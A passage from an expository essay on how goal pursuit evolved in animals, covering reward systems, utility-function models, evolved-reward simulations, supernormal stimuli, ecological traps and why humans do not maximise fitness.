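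Human habits may be easier to see when people have no time to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys in response to symbols, some for several days, and then changed which keys were correct. Given enough time, people pressed the new keys. When they had to respond within a fraction of a second, those who had practised longest often pressed the old ones. Long practice may create habits that people usually suppress in the second or so that most experiments allow. But a rat in a devaluation test also has time to stop itself, so this would not explain why practice makes rats so much more likely to fail the test.

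## How selection can produce animals that pursue goals

A rat may press a lever to get food one week and out of habit a few weeks later, so a single animal can control its behaviour in more than one way. In a common account of how these kinds of control evolved, reflexes came first, followed by drives, then preferences, then represented goals. Each addition makes behaviour more flexible but requires more energy, nervous tissue or time. Animals keep the older kinds of control alongside the newer ones, so humans have reflexes such as blinking as well as long-term goals such as saving for a pension.

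### From reflexes to represented goals

A reflex links a stimulus to a response, as when a puff of air makes a person blink. It is fast and needs few neurons. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) compares such links to a car's airbag, which a sensor can trigger without any connection to the car's other controls. But nothing other than the stimulus affects the response. A frog that snapped by reflex at every passing insect would do so even when it was full or a heron was standing next to it.

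A *drive* is an internal state, such as hunger, that pushes an animal towards one kind of behaviour. Drives make behaviour depend on what the animal needs, but the animal has to keep track of those needs, and two drives can push it towards incompatible actions. The simplest solution is for one drive always to override the other. Spurrett's example is a sea slug that eats almost anything. It would eat its own eggs, but a hormone released during egg-laying suppresses eating, so the slug doesn't need to represent its eggs as bad food.

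But a fixed order wastes opportunities. If fear always overrides hunger, a starving animal will abandon a large meal to avoid a tiny risk. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that can guide many actions and be weighed against other rankings. An animal with preferences can stay at the meal when it is starving and leave when it is nearly full. Hungry animals do often accept risks that well-fed ones avoid.

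To make such trade-offs, an animal needs some way to compare food with safety, water and rest. Calories can't be the common measure, because sometimes the animal lacks water or time instead. In 1996 Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits. The rats traded one off against the other, even when one option combined both. Shizgal and Conover concluded that orderly choice requires the brain to represent value on a single scale. Spurrett defends the weaker claim that such a scale is a good way to choose efficiently.

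Preferences, in Spurrett's sense, are states that represent how valuable an action or situation is, but they need not represent the action's goal. A rat could attach a high value to pressing a lever without anticipating the sugar, and would then fail a devaluation test. A rat that also represents the sugar would pass, but it has to remember what each action leads to and use this knowledge when choosing, which takes longer than looking up a stored value.

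### When preferences are worth their cost

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment, meaning variety that affects how the organism should behave. Reed warblers face such variety because cuckoos lay eggs in some of their nests. Suppose that one nest in ten contains a cuckoo egg, that a warbler loses four chicks if it raises the cuckoo, and that it loses one if it throws out one of its own eggs by mistake. A warbler that accepts every egg loses an average of 0.4 chicks per nest.

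Now suppose a warbler uses a cue, such as having seen a cuckoo nearby, to decide whether to reject an egg. It rejects 70 per cent of cuckoo eggs, but also throws out one of its own eggs in 20 per cent of the nests without a cuckoo egg. It loses 0.12 chicks to cuckoos and 0.18 to mistakes, or 0.3 in total, so it does better using the cue. If it made the mistake in 40 per cent of those nests, it would lose 0.48 in total and do better to accept every egg. A varied environment therefore favours flexible behaviour only if the animal's cues are reliable enough.

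This explains why animals might evolve to track the world, but not why they would need preferences. Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that most animals don't need them. Cuckoos benefit from deceiving warblers, but the parts of a warbler's body all benefit from its survival, so its internal signals are mostly reliable. An animal with reliable signals of hunger and thirst can manage with drives in a fairly fixed order. Sterelny thought that drives stop being enough as an animal gains more options and pursues goals that no bodily signal indicates. Someone making a spear for next month's hunt, for example, doesn't feel a lack of spears the way they would feel thirst. He thought that even humans had moved only part of the way from drives to preferences.

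Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be hard to use. Some sweeteners trigger the receptors for sugar without supplying any energy. To tell whether the body is too cold, the brain has to combine signals from receptors that are unevenly spread over it. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the human nose, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal that knows what its body needs must still work out which action would best meet those needs. Even an animal that switches between distinct modes, such as foraging and defending its territory, must choose among foods while foraging and decide when to switch.

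Spurrett therefore expects selection to favour preferences when the animal can use the same muscles for competing purposes, when simple cues are not enough to guide it, and when the benefits outweigh the burden of the extra machinery. Suitable variants must also be available for selection to act on. He admits that part of his disagreement with Sterelny is about words, because drives that vary in strength and compete with one another already do some of what he attributes to preferences. The rest of the disagreement depends on whether animals make trade-offs, and the evidence from rats and hungry foragers supports Spurrett.

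In *Efficient Cognition* (2018), the philosopher Armin Schulz emphasises that representing goals can also save neural resources. An animal that relies on reflexes has to store a separate response for each situation. If many of those responses serve the same goal, the animal can instead represent the goal once and work out the responses as needed. This also makes it easier to adjust when circumstances change. But working out a response takes time, attention and memory, so reflexes remain better for urgent and predictable dangers. Schulz's account fits well with Spurrett's, since better choices and a simpler nervous system can both raise fitness.

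Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that information about the world is of little use to an animal that cannot set priorities. On this view, animals needed something like preferences, at least in a simple form, before elaborate beliefs could bring them a net benefit.

### Inheriting a learner instead of a list of responses

Schulz's argument about storage also applies to what an animal inherits. An animal that meets 1,000 kinds of situation, with four possible actions in each, would need to inherit 2,000 bits for a complete table of responses, because specifying one of four actions takes two bits. It could instead inherit a *reward system* that marks one of those situations, such as having food in its mouth, as good. Specifying that situation takes only about ten bits. If the animal can also learn which actions lead to it, it can fill in the table during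 its life.

This affects how quickly selection can produce the animal. At Kimura's estimated rate of 0.29 bits per generation, selection would take about 7,000 generations to produce the table and about 35 to produce the mark. The rate is uncertain, but the table needs 200 times as much information regardless. If a river changes course and half the responses become wrong, an animal with a fixed table needs many generations of further selection, whereas an animal that learns needs only practice.

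Practice can be dangerous, since an animal can't learn from falling off a cliff if the fall kills it. It also takes time. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, imagines two species that are equally capable as adults. One starts at 98 per cent of its adult performance, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and it reproduces sooner. Learning is worthwhile when it leads to better adult performance. For example, a fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees but have to learn where the fruit grows locally.

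The 2,000-bit comparison leaves out the learner, which the genome also has to encode. If the learner takes 5,000 bits, then the learner with one goal takes 5,010, far more than the table. However, the same learner can serve several goals. For three separate problems of this size, three tables take 6,000 bits and the learner with three goals takes 5,030. Nobody knows how many bits a learner really takes, so these figures only illustrate how the answer depends on the learner's size and the number of goals it serves.

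The comparison also exaggerates how much inherited information fixed behaviour requires, because a table with a simple pattern can be compressed. The rule "move towards the smell of food" might replace hundreds of entries. Learning has its clearest advantage when the right responses depend on local facts that no short inherited rule could cover.

Any learner will also do badly in some possible worlds because, as Zador points out, a version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning. Animals therefore need built-in assumptions that suit their own world, such as that an action's effects usually follow soon after it, and selection has to supply these too. But selection need not have produced a complete learner in one step, since even a slight tendency to repeat what has just brought food could be useful.

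### The genomic bottleneck

Zador compares the size of the genome with the information needed to list every connection in a brain. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. Naming one of 302 neurons takes a little over eight bits, so naming the target of every synapse takes about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome has around 100 million base pairs, which is more than enough to store this information.

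The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ synapses each, or at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome's three billion base pairs can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. Zador describes the shortfall as at least six orders of magnitude. His figures give a slightly smaller factor, about 600,000, but this doesn't change his conclusion. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of the human one, would be too small by a factor of roughly 15,000.

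Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. Genomes can overcome it by specifying rules for growing connections. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), a later paper from Zador's laboratory, describes a rule that produces a grid of any size by connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbours. Other rules connect cells according to the molecules on their surfaces.

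The genome has room for more than a few goals and a general-purpose learner. A short rule can produce complex fixed behaviour, and Zador uses the bottleneck to argue that much of what animals do is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The human genome could store three million copies of the 2,000-bit table, so storage space can't be the main reason to inherit a learner. It is much harder for selection to find the right bits, protect them from harmful mutations and replace them when conditions change.

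Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because rules that have to build many circuits are more likely to work in new circumstances. The areas of the cortex that process sight and sound, for example, have quite similar wiring. The reward system might likewise use one rule to strengthen actions that succeed in getting food, water or warmth. But the bottleneck doesn't explain which outcomes an animal will find rewarding.

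### Why animals value food as well as offspring

Economists have approached that question by modeling an animal's tastes as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. The animal chooses the action with the highest expected number, and the economists work out which utility function would give it the highest fitness. They treat this as a design problem and often call nature the designer, as shorthand for mutation and selection acting over many generations.

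Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to discover which is best by playing them. An animal choosing where to forage has much the same problem. In Robson's model, individuals with a utility function based on the expected number of offspring can adapt quickly to payouts they know nothing about, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities.

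However, real animals also value food, warmth and sex. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) reports one of Robson's explanations for this. An animal eats thousands of meals but has few offspring, so it would have too small a sample to learn from if it valued only offspring. If it also finds certain nutrients rewarding, it can learn from every meal.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain the same fact by dividing the relevant information into two kinds. Selection over many generations can reflect lasting facts, such as that fatty food helps survival, but only the individual can see where the prey is today. An individual that knew everything could simply maximise its offspring, but nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects the health of their children. People do seem to like the smell of mates with compatible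 immune systems. At the other extreme, inherited rewards could specify the best action in every circumstance, but that would require an immense list.

Rayo and Robson show that, under certain conditions, a fairly simple utility function leads to the best choice given both kinds of information:

U = y + α(x, s)

Here y is the quality-adjusted number of offspring, x is the action, and s stands for the lasting facts. The term α is an extra reward or penalty for the action itself. The individual uses what it can see to predict y, and α corrects for what the individual doesn't know. With this function, an individual would give up some expected offspring for more food, even though the function evolved because it raised fitness.

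Samuelson and Swinkels ask how large the extra reward should be. In their model, an animal can eat or refuse a food. Its chance of surviving to reproduce is p if it eats and q if it refuses, and it forms an estimate δ of the difference p − q. Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1, and eating has an additional utility of y (which no longer stands for offspring). The animal therefore eats if y + δ is greater than zero. The best value of y satisfies

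E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

When the animal is undecided, eating and refusing should on average be equally good for its fitness. If the animal judges the evidence correctly, y should be zero and it needs no taste for food, because it will eat from understanding the benefits.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The chance of surviving to reproduce after refusing, q, is always 1/3, but the animal doesn't know this. Its estimate of q is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best extra utility for eating is then 1/3. Without it, the animal survives to reproduce 50 per cent of the time, and with it about 52.5 per cent. Perfect information would raise this to 55.6 per cent. A taste for eating therefore makes up for just under half of what the animal loses through its poor information.

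Tastes therefore need not match the average value of the things animals like. They correct an animal's mistakes in close decisions, so something valuable may need no extra reward if the animal already understands its value. People don't need to enjoy courtship for its own sake if they enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it. Conversely, an urge should be very strong when an individual's own judgement is nearly worthless. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is why people can refrain from blinking for only a few seconds.

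Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain temptation. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt but poor information about the risk of famine. He could then benefit from wanting meat more when it is in front of him than when he is deciding whether to hunt. This would explain why cashews are harder to resist in a bowl than in the pantry. But the model shows only that such a pattern could be advantageous, and it depends on the animal using one rule to interpret every kind of evidence. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic, though they reasonably expect any brain to have fewer rules than there are situations.

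All these models describe the best utility function, on the assumption that selection would come close to it. But the best variant may never arise, as the studies of RNA and simulated tiles showed. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, also objects that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary work that lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The models are therefore more convincing as explanations of why animals value several things than as predictions of exactly how much they value each.

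### Why satisfaction depends on expectations

Tolman's disappointed rats seem to have compared the sunflower seed with the bran mash they had expected. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain why selection might favour this kind of comparison. They treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions, and assume that the brain can produce only so much happiness or unhappiness and can't distinguish two options whose expected happiness is nearly the same.

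Suppose an animal collects fruit, and let V(y) be its happiness, from 0 to 1, after collecting an amount y. The amount depends partly on luck. Let f₁(y) be the probability density of each amount from the best tree, and f₂(y) the same for a slightly worse tree. The difference in expected happiness between the trees is

∫ V(y) [f₁(y) − f₂(y)] dy

The larger this difference is, the more easily the animal can tell which tree is better. The difference is largest when V is 1 wherever f₁ is larger than f₂ and 0 wherever it is smaller. If both densities are bell curves of the same width, they cross once, halfway between the two averages. The best happiness function is therefore a step, with the animal unhappy below the crossing point and happy above it. As the worse tree becomes more like the best one, the crossing point moves towards the average amount from the best tree, which is what the animal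 should expect if it chooses well.

For example, suppose the best tree yields 10 kilograms of fruit on average, the next best yields 9, and each tree's yield varies by luck with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. If happiness rose steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 kilograms, the average difference in happiness between the trees would be 0.05. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilograms, the animal would be happy about 60 per cent of the time at the best tree and 40 per cent at the other, a difference of 0.2. An animal that can't detect differences smaller than 0.1 would notice the difference of 0.2 but not the difference of 0.05.

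In a bad year, the trees might yield 5 and 4 kilograms. If the step stayed at 9.5, the animal would be unhappy almost every time, and the difference between the trees would shrink to about 0.01. Moving the step down to 4.5 restores the difference to 0.2. So happiness works best as a guide if the standard changes with what the animal can expect. In Rayo and Becker's model, an individual's standard rises with its own past results and its peers' current results. The individual also gets used to its peers' success, so a lasting improvement in their results bothers it less over time.

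Both limits are necessary for this result. If happiness had no upper or lower bound, it could rise steeply enough to make every difference noticeable. If the brain could detect any difference, however small, any function that rose with the amount of fruit would rank the trees correctly. The assumptions seem plausible, but the model doesn't show that habituation evolved for this reason. It might also be a side effect of how neurons work, since many signal a change from a recent average more readily than an absolute amount.

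An animal that foresaw how quickly it would get used to success might not try as hard. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, suggest that selection could reduce this problem by making the satisfaction people expect when they choose differ from what they later feel. This might explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy the results of their choices.

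### Two simulations of evolved rewards

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation of organisms whose sense of what was good could evolve. The organisms lived on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to shelter in, and they could see up to four cells away in each of four directions. Each organism inherited two small neural networks. One evaluated the organism's situation and stayed the same throughout its life, while the other determined its moves and changed through learning. If a move led to a situation that the first network rated higher than the previous one, the organism became more likely to make that move in similar situations.

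Ackley and Littman let organisms reproduce when they gathered enough energy and die when they starved or suffered too much damage, without scoring them. An organism's offspring inherited its genes, with occasional mutations, but none of its learning. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest before dying out, and those with learning alone lasted longer than those with evolution alone. This makes sense because inherited evaluations could improve behaviour within a single lifetime, while evolution alone had to find good movements directly.

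They also followed one long-lived population and measured which genes changed least, since selection removes changes to genes that matter. For roughly the first 600,000 time steps, genes that made plants seem good changed less than genes for moving towards plants. Selection was maintaining the goal, while organisms learned the behaviour. Later the pattern reversed. Approaching plants had become innate, much as the correct switches spread among Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms, so it mattered less whether an organism also valued plants.

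Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg asked in 2010 which reward would produce the fittest learner. In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes that could contain food. When it opened a box, it had one time step to take the food before the food disappeared. An open box then had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The animal's fitness was the number of times it ate. They tried many reward functions with the same learning method and compared the average fitness each produced.

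In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of the animal's life. An animal that found only eating rewarding had no reason to learn about them, so it had to start from scratch when food appeared. The best reward function also made opening boxes rewarding, although opening a box did not by itself increase fitness. Animals with this reward function practised on empty boxes and ate more once the food arrived. Their practice would look like play or curiosity to an observer.

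This is the clearest of these examples of the best reward differing from fitness. The difference depended on the learner's limitations, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. An animal that already knew how the boxes worked and when food would arrive could have done as well with eating as its only reward. The researchers searched through the reward functions themselves instead of letting them evolve, so Ackley and Littman's simulation is better evidence that mutation and selection can find useful rewards, at least in a small world with a learner already in place.

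### Whether goal pursuit evolved more than once

Goal pursuit in distantly related animals is good evidence that evolution produces it easily, but only if those animals evolved it independently. Crows and rats look like good candidates, since both solve problems flexibly but their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and their forebrains are structured very differently. Mammals have a layered neocortex, while birds do much of the corresponding processing in dense clusters of neurons.

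Three studies published in *Science* in 2025 compared these brains. In one of them, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues studied how sensory circuits develop in chickens, mice and geckos. The circuits do similar jobs, but their neurons arise at different times and in different regions of the embryo's brain. The researchers concluded that advanced sensory processing probably evolved separately in birds and mammals.

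The other two studies found more inheritance from the common ancestor. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues reported that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many types of excitatory neuron have diverged. But some excitatory neurons in birds resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Nikolai Hecker, Stein Aerts and colleagues found a similar resemblance in the DNA that controls which genes these neurons use. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved partly different circuits from a partly shared set of cell types.

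None of these studies tested goals, and the brain structures most closely involved in reward seem much older. Lampreys, whose ancestors separated from those of other living vertebrates about half a billion years ago, have the basic circuits of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum and helps select actions. Birds and mammals probably inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Later elaborations in birds and mammals are evidence that evolution can produce clever ways of pursuing goals by more than one route, but not that goal pursuit itself began twice.

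Insects, crustaceans and cephalopods are more distant relatives. Spurrett notes that all three groups include species that learn from reward, and that dopamine or related molecules have similar roles in their behaviour. Reward learning could be very old, or several lineages could have adapted the same molecules separately. He leaves open whether preferences evolved once, like hearts, or many times, like eyes. He sees a hint of how preferences began in the fact that dopamine affects movement in nematodes, which he describes as apparently unable to learn from reward. Perhaps circuits for coordinating movement evolved first and later came to rank actions as well.

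How many times goal pursuit evolved also depends on which ability we count. Reward learning might have a single ancient origin even if represented goals evolved separately in vertebrates and octopuses. Researchers could test whether octopuses represent goals by giving them the two-action test that Colwill and Rescorla gave rats. If octopuses passed, separate origins would be more likely than a shared one, because the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates probably had a very simple nervous system.

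## Why animals do not aim at spreading their genes

A great tit feeds its chicks in response to their calls and gaping mouths. This helps spread its genes, but as far as anyone knows, nothing in its brain represents genes. In the economists' models, the best reward for an animal can differ from fitness. Many evolutionary psychologists go further and hold that no animal is built to pursue fitness.

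An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped earlier bearers to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that past conditions alone explain an animal's adaptations, because selection has no foresight. They later wrote, in a phrase quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". The wiki gives the example that if taste adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Instead, they still like the foods that were useful to like when food was scarce.

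*Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) defended the same view against researchers who treated human behaviour as a pursuit of reproductive success. Robin Dunbar, for example, had suggested in 1988 that the varied social lives within a species might all follow from a single rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. Symons replied that a brain with only this rule would be like a chess program with only the rule "win", which would have no way to choose a move. A chess program needs ways to judge positions, and an animal needs ways to tell good food from bad and a predator from a mate.

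This thesis is about what motivates an animal, which is a separate question from whether its behaviour serves its fitness. People who step out of the way of a truck probably leave more descendants than people who don't, but they do it to avoid being hit. An adaptation can also go along with low reproductive success. Symons points out that if fever evolved to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children, because they were the most seriously ill. So we can accept that animals merely execute adaptations and still think that they usually do what is good for their fitness. To find out what an animal is pursuing, we need cases in which fitness no longer correlates with its *proxy*, the thing it correlated with in the past.

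### Giant eggs, beer bottles and wet-looking roads

Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues created such cases with dummies. When they offered an oystercatcher its own egg, a larger gull's egg and a dummy twice as long as the gull's egg, it usually tried to sit on the dummy. Herring gull chicks peck at a parent's bill, which has a red spot, to get food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked about a quarter more often at a thin red rod with three white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head. Tinbergen used the term *supernormal stimulus* for an object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one does.

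An oystercatcher that preferred larger eggs would have had healthier eggs to sit on, and no ancestor ever met an egg too big to hatch, so selection did not set an upper limit on the preference. These experiments show what the birds respond to, but not that the response harmed them outside the experiment. A similar response does harm reed warblers in the wild when they raise a cuckoo. A single cuckoo chick can call as rapidly as a whole brood of hungry reed warblers, and its foster parents bring it about as much food as they would bring to a brood.

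In September 1981, two entomologists in Western Australia saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle (Australian Geographic, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). They then placed four such bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted them in all (KUNC, *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name*, 2013). None left until the researchers removed it, and one held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so the beetles were not attracted by beer. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to the light reflected from its small bumps, which resembles the light reflected from a female's pitted wing cases.

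Their trial was small, and the explanation rests largely on this resemblance. In the Live Science interview *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, the researchers said that males of many species make mating errors, while females hardly ever seem to, because sperm take few resources to produce. A male that is too choosy may miss a real female, so he can do better by trying anything that looks roughly right. But this explains a brief mistake better than a long one. Ants were dragging the beetles off, and parts of many dead beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

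The evidence about the cue is better for insects that lay their eggs in water. Many of them find ponds and streams by the light reflected from the surface, which is mostly horizontally polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate from side to side. Asphalt, glass and dark car paint polarise light in the same way, sometimes more strongly than water. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics described mayflies laying masses of eggs on dry roads in Hungary, where the eggs die. In their tests, the mayflies gathered over shiny black plastic and largely ignored shiny white plastic and matt black cloth. Later studies by Kriska, Horváth and others found that red and black cars and glass buildings also attract water insects. In 2010 Horváth and colleagues reported that dividing a dark solar panel with thin white lines made it much less attractive to these insects.

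An *ecological trap* is a place that animals like at least as much as other available places, even though they do worse there. A mayfly that aimed at having living descendants, and could tell that a road was dry, would leave, but one that simply lays eggs where the light is polarised will keep laying. These experiments also help answer the biologist Austin Hughes's 1987 objection that past advantages are a weak explanation of present behaviour. Such an explanation is weak if a researcher can invent a past advantage for anything, but here the proposed adaptation correctly predicts which new surfaces will attract the insects and how to prevent the attraction.

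### Human cases

In Israeli kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups. In 1971 Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people raised in kibbutzim and found none between two people who had been together without a break for their first six years. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by an inherited mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone who was a constant companion in early childhood. In most ancestral families those companions were siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding, but in a kibbutz it ruled out suitable, unrelated partners. In 2009, however, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported that many of the 60 people they interviewed who had grown up in kibbutzim had been attracted to their peers, so social pressure may explain part of the pattern.

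Drugs are a more direct example. Symons cites an anthropologist who studied the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. Some Efe walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, to get enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to have wives. There is no reason to expect this behaviour to serve fitness, because it satisfies a reward system that evolved before these drugs were available.

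Human behaviour departs furthest from maximising fitness in the number of children people have. Symons observes that most people in industrial societies knowingly choose to have far fewer children than they could, since they can see people much like themselves raising large families. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that, at current birth rates worldwide, a woman would have about 2.25 children in her lifetime, compared with about five in the early 1960s. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population stable without migration. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75.

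Parents who aim to spread their genes might still have few children. A bird may raise more young from a smaller clutch, and human parents have limited their families for a very long time. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. A mother who has to carry her children from camp to camp may lose both if she tries to keep two infants alive. We therefore need to know whether small modern families lead to more descendants in later generations, for example because well-educated children go on to have more children of their own.

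Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested this in 1995 with interviews of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The children of men with large families did have less education and lower incomes. But these men also had more grandchildren, and the researchers found no point at which an additional child reduced the number of grandchildren. Most of the men therefore had far fewer children than would have maximised their number of grandchildren. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that people have evolved to invest in their children as long as this makes a clear difference. In a modern economy, where more schooling keeps bringing higher wages, this leads parents to spend a great deal on a few children.

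Counting grandchildren might still measure success too early, because a family's wealth could protect later generations. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson reported on about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants up to 2009. Smaller families again produced better-educated and richer descendants, but fewer of them, even among great-grandchildren. Neither study can rule out a benefit that appears only in a famine or a war. But that benefit would have to be large to make up for having so many fewer descendants, and there is no sign that parents have it in mind.

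### Four explanations

One explanation of why animals do not aim at fitness is that none of their ancestors could represent it. People had no concept of fitness until recently, and selection cannot favour a desire for something that no brain can represent. This explanation also fits the fact that learning about fitness rarely makes anyone want it. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children, mostly by donating sperm, to stop donating. Many other men know that they could have dozens of children this way with little effort, but do not want to.

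People could represent children and grandchildren long before they knew about genes. If the lack of a concept of genes were the only obstacle, selection could have made people want as many descendants as possible, which would have been a close substitute for wanting to spread their genes. The missing concept explains why nobody is born wanting to raise the frequency of their genes, but it explains much less about why people settle for two children.

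Another explanation is that fitness gives feedback too late and too rarely for an animal to learn from it. A woman who helps her brother will never see how her help changed the number of copies of her genes a century later. Selection can respond to such effects even though she cannot learn from them. If delay is the problem, animals should use reproductive results as feedback when those results arrive in time, and some do. In many bird species, pairs that lose a brood are more likely to nest somewhere else the following year. However, delay mainly explains why animals don't learn to value fitness. An animal could instead inherit a desire for many descendants, although it would still have trouble finding out how to satisfy it.

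Proxies may also have been simpler and good enough. A bird that sits on whatever eggs are in its nest doesn't need to recognise its own, and it makes no mistakes if no other bird lays there. If this explanation is right, proxies should become more exact where mistakes do more harm. Birds that cuckoos have long exploited often reject eggs that look wrong, while species that cuckoos have never used usually accept them. This is good evidence that selection refines a proxy when the cruder version does too much harm. It also suggests we should expect imprecise proxies wherever imprecision used to be harmless, as with the oystercatcher's preference for large eggs.

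The last explanation is that the environment changed faster than selection could follow. Even the strongly favoured gene in the wolf example needed about fifty generations to become common. Fifty human generations take well over a thousand years, and the contraceptive pill has been available for fewer than three generations. If speed is the problem, the mismatch should be worst where conditions are newest, and it should shrink if conditions then stay the same. There is a little evidence that selection can catch up. In 2011 Emmanuel Milot and colleagues reported that on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, women's age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and that part of the change appeared to be genetic. This shows that selection can act on human reproduction within a few generations. But the islanders did not yet use modern contraception, so the study does not show that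 selection will undo the present decline.

Rapid change cannot be the whole explanation. The oystercatcher must already have had a preference for larger eggs, with no upper limit, when Tinbergen offered it a giant dummy egg. Changes of this kind expose a difference between the proxy and fitness that already existed. Animals generally don't aim at fitness, whether they are mayflies on an unspoiled river or people in Seoul. This therefore has more to do with late feedback about fitness and with proxies that are easy to detect. The size of the fall in human fertility has more to do with the speed of change. Simulations like Ackley and Littman's could separate these causes further. Researchers could let simulated organisms perceive how many living descendants they have, in a world that never changes, and see whether selection still gives them a taste for plants instead of a desire for descendants.

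### Was fitness ever the target?

All this assumes that fitness is what evolution selects for, and so a sensible thing to compare an animal's goals with. Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that evolution instead selects for particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines a breeder who keeps 100 peppered moths and likes pale ones. The breeder mates all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds contributes a hundred sperm or eggs, the gene version for paleness leaves 45 copies for every one there was before, and the version for darkness leaves 32.5. The pale version therefore has the higher fitness, but it would be odd to say the breeder was aiming for high fitness. The breeder wanted pale moths, and the figures only measure how strongly the breeding favoured them.

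Sotala says the same of natural selection. When soot blackened English trees, birds caught more of the pale moths and dark ones spread. When the air became cleaner, pale ones spread again, so selection had no single trait as its target throughout. Selection also doesn't reliably raise the average fitness of a population. If some bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and get more light, so at first they spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, and each produces less fruit than the original bushes did because it uses so much energy to grow wood.

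The obvious reply is that a breeder's choice of colour determines the fitness of the gene versions, whereas in the wild colour mattered only because it affected which moths birds ate. If birds had suddenly gone blind, natural selection for dark moths would have stopped, while a breeder who liked dark moths would have carried on. Through every change of colour, the types that left more descendants became more common, so the traits that natural selection favours are not an arbitrary series.

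This reply is right about what the episodes have in common, but it does not show that evolution has a target the way a breeder does. It follows almost directly from the definition of fitness that types with higher expected contributions tend to spread. A process aiming at fitness would also presumably avoid turning fruitful bushes into less fruitful trees. Sotala is therefore right that evolution does not aim at fitness, or at anything else. We can still use fitness as a standard of comparison and ask whether an animal's goals lead it to do what would spread its type under present conditions.

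Sotala also argues that humans still want what selection made them want. This includes sex, having children and looking after them, and people weigh these desires differently in different circumstances. Most people still want children. He cites a 2022 survey in which only about 22 per cent of adults neither had children nor wanted any. The thesis that organisms execute adaptations also implies that old desires persist. This is consistent with the evidence from Albuquerque, because the same desires can lead to much lower fitness once circumstances change.

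### What human numbers can show

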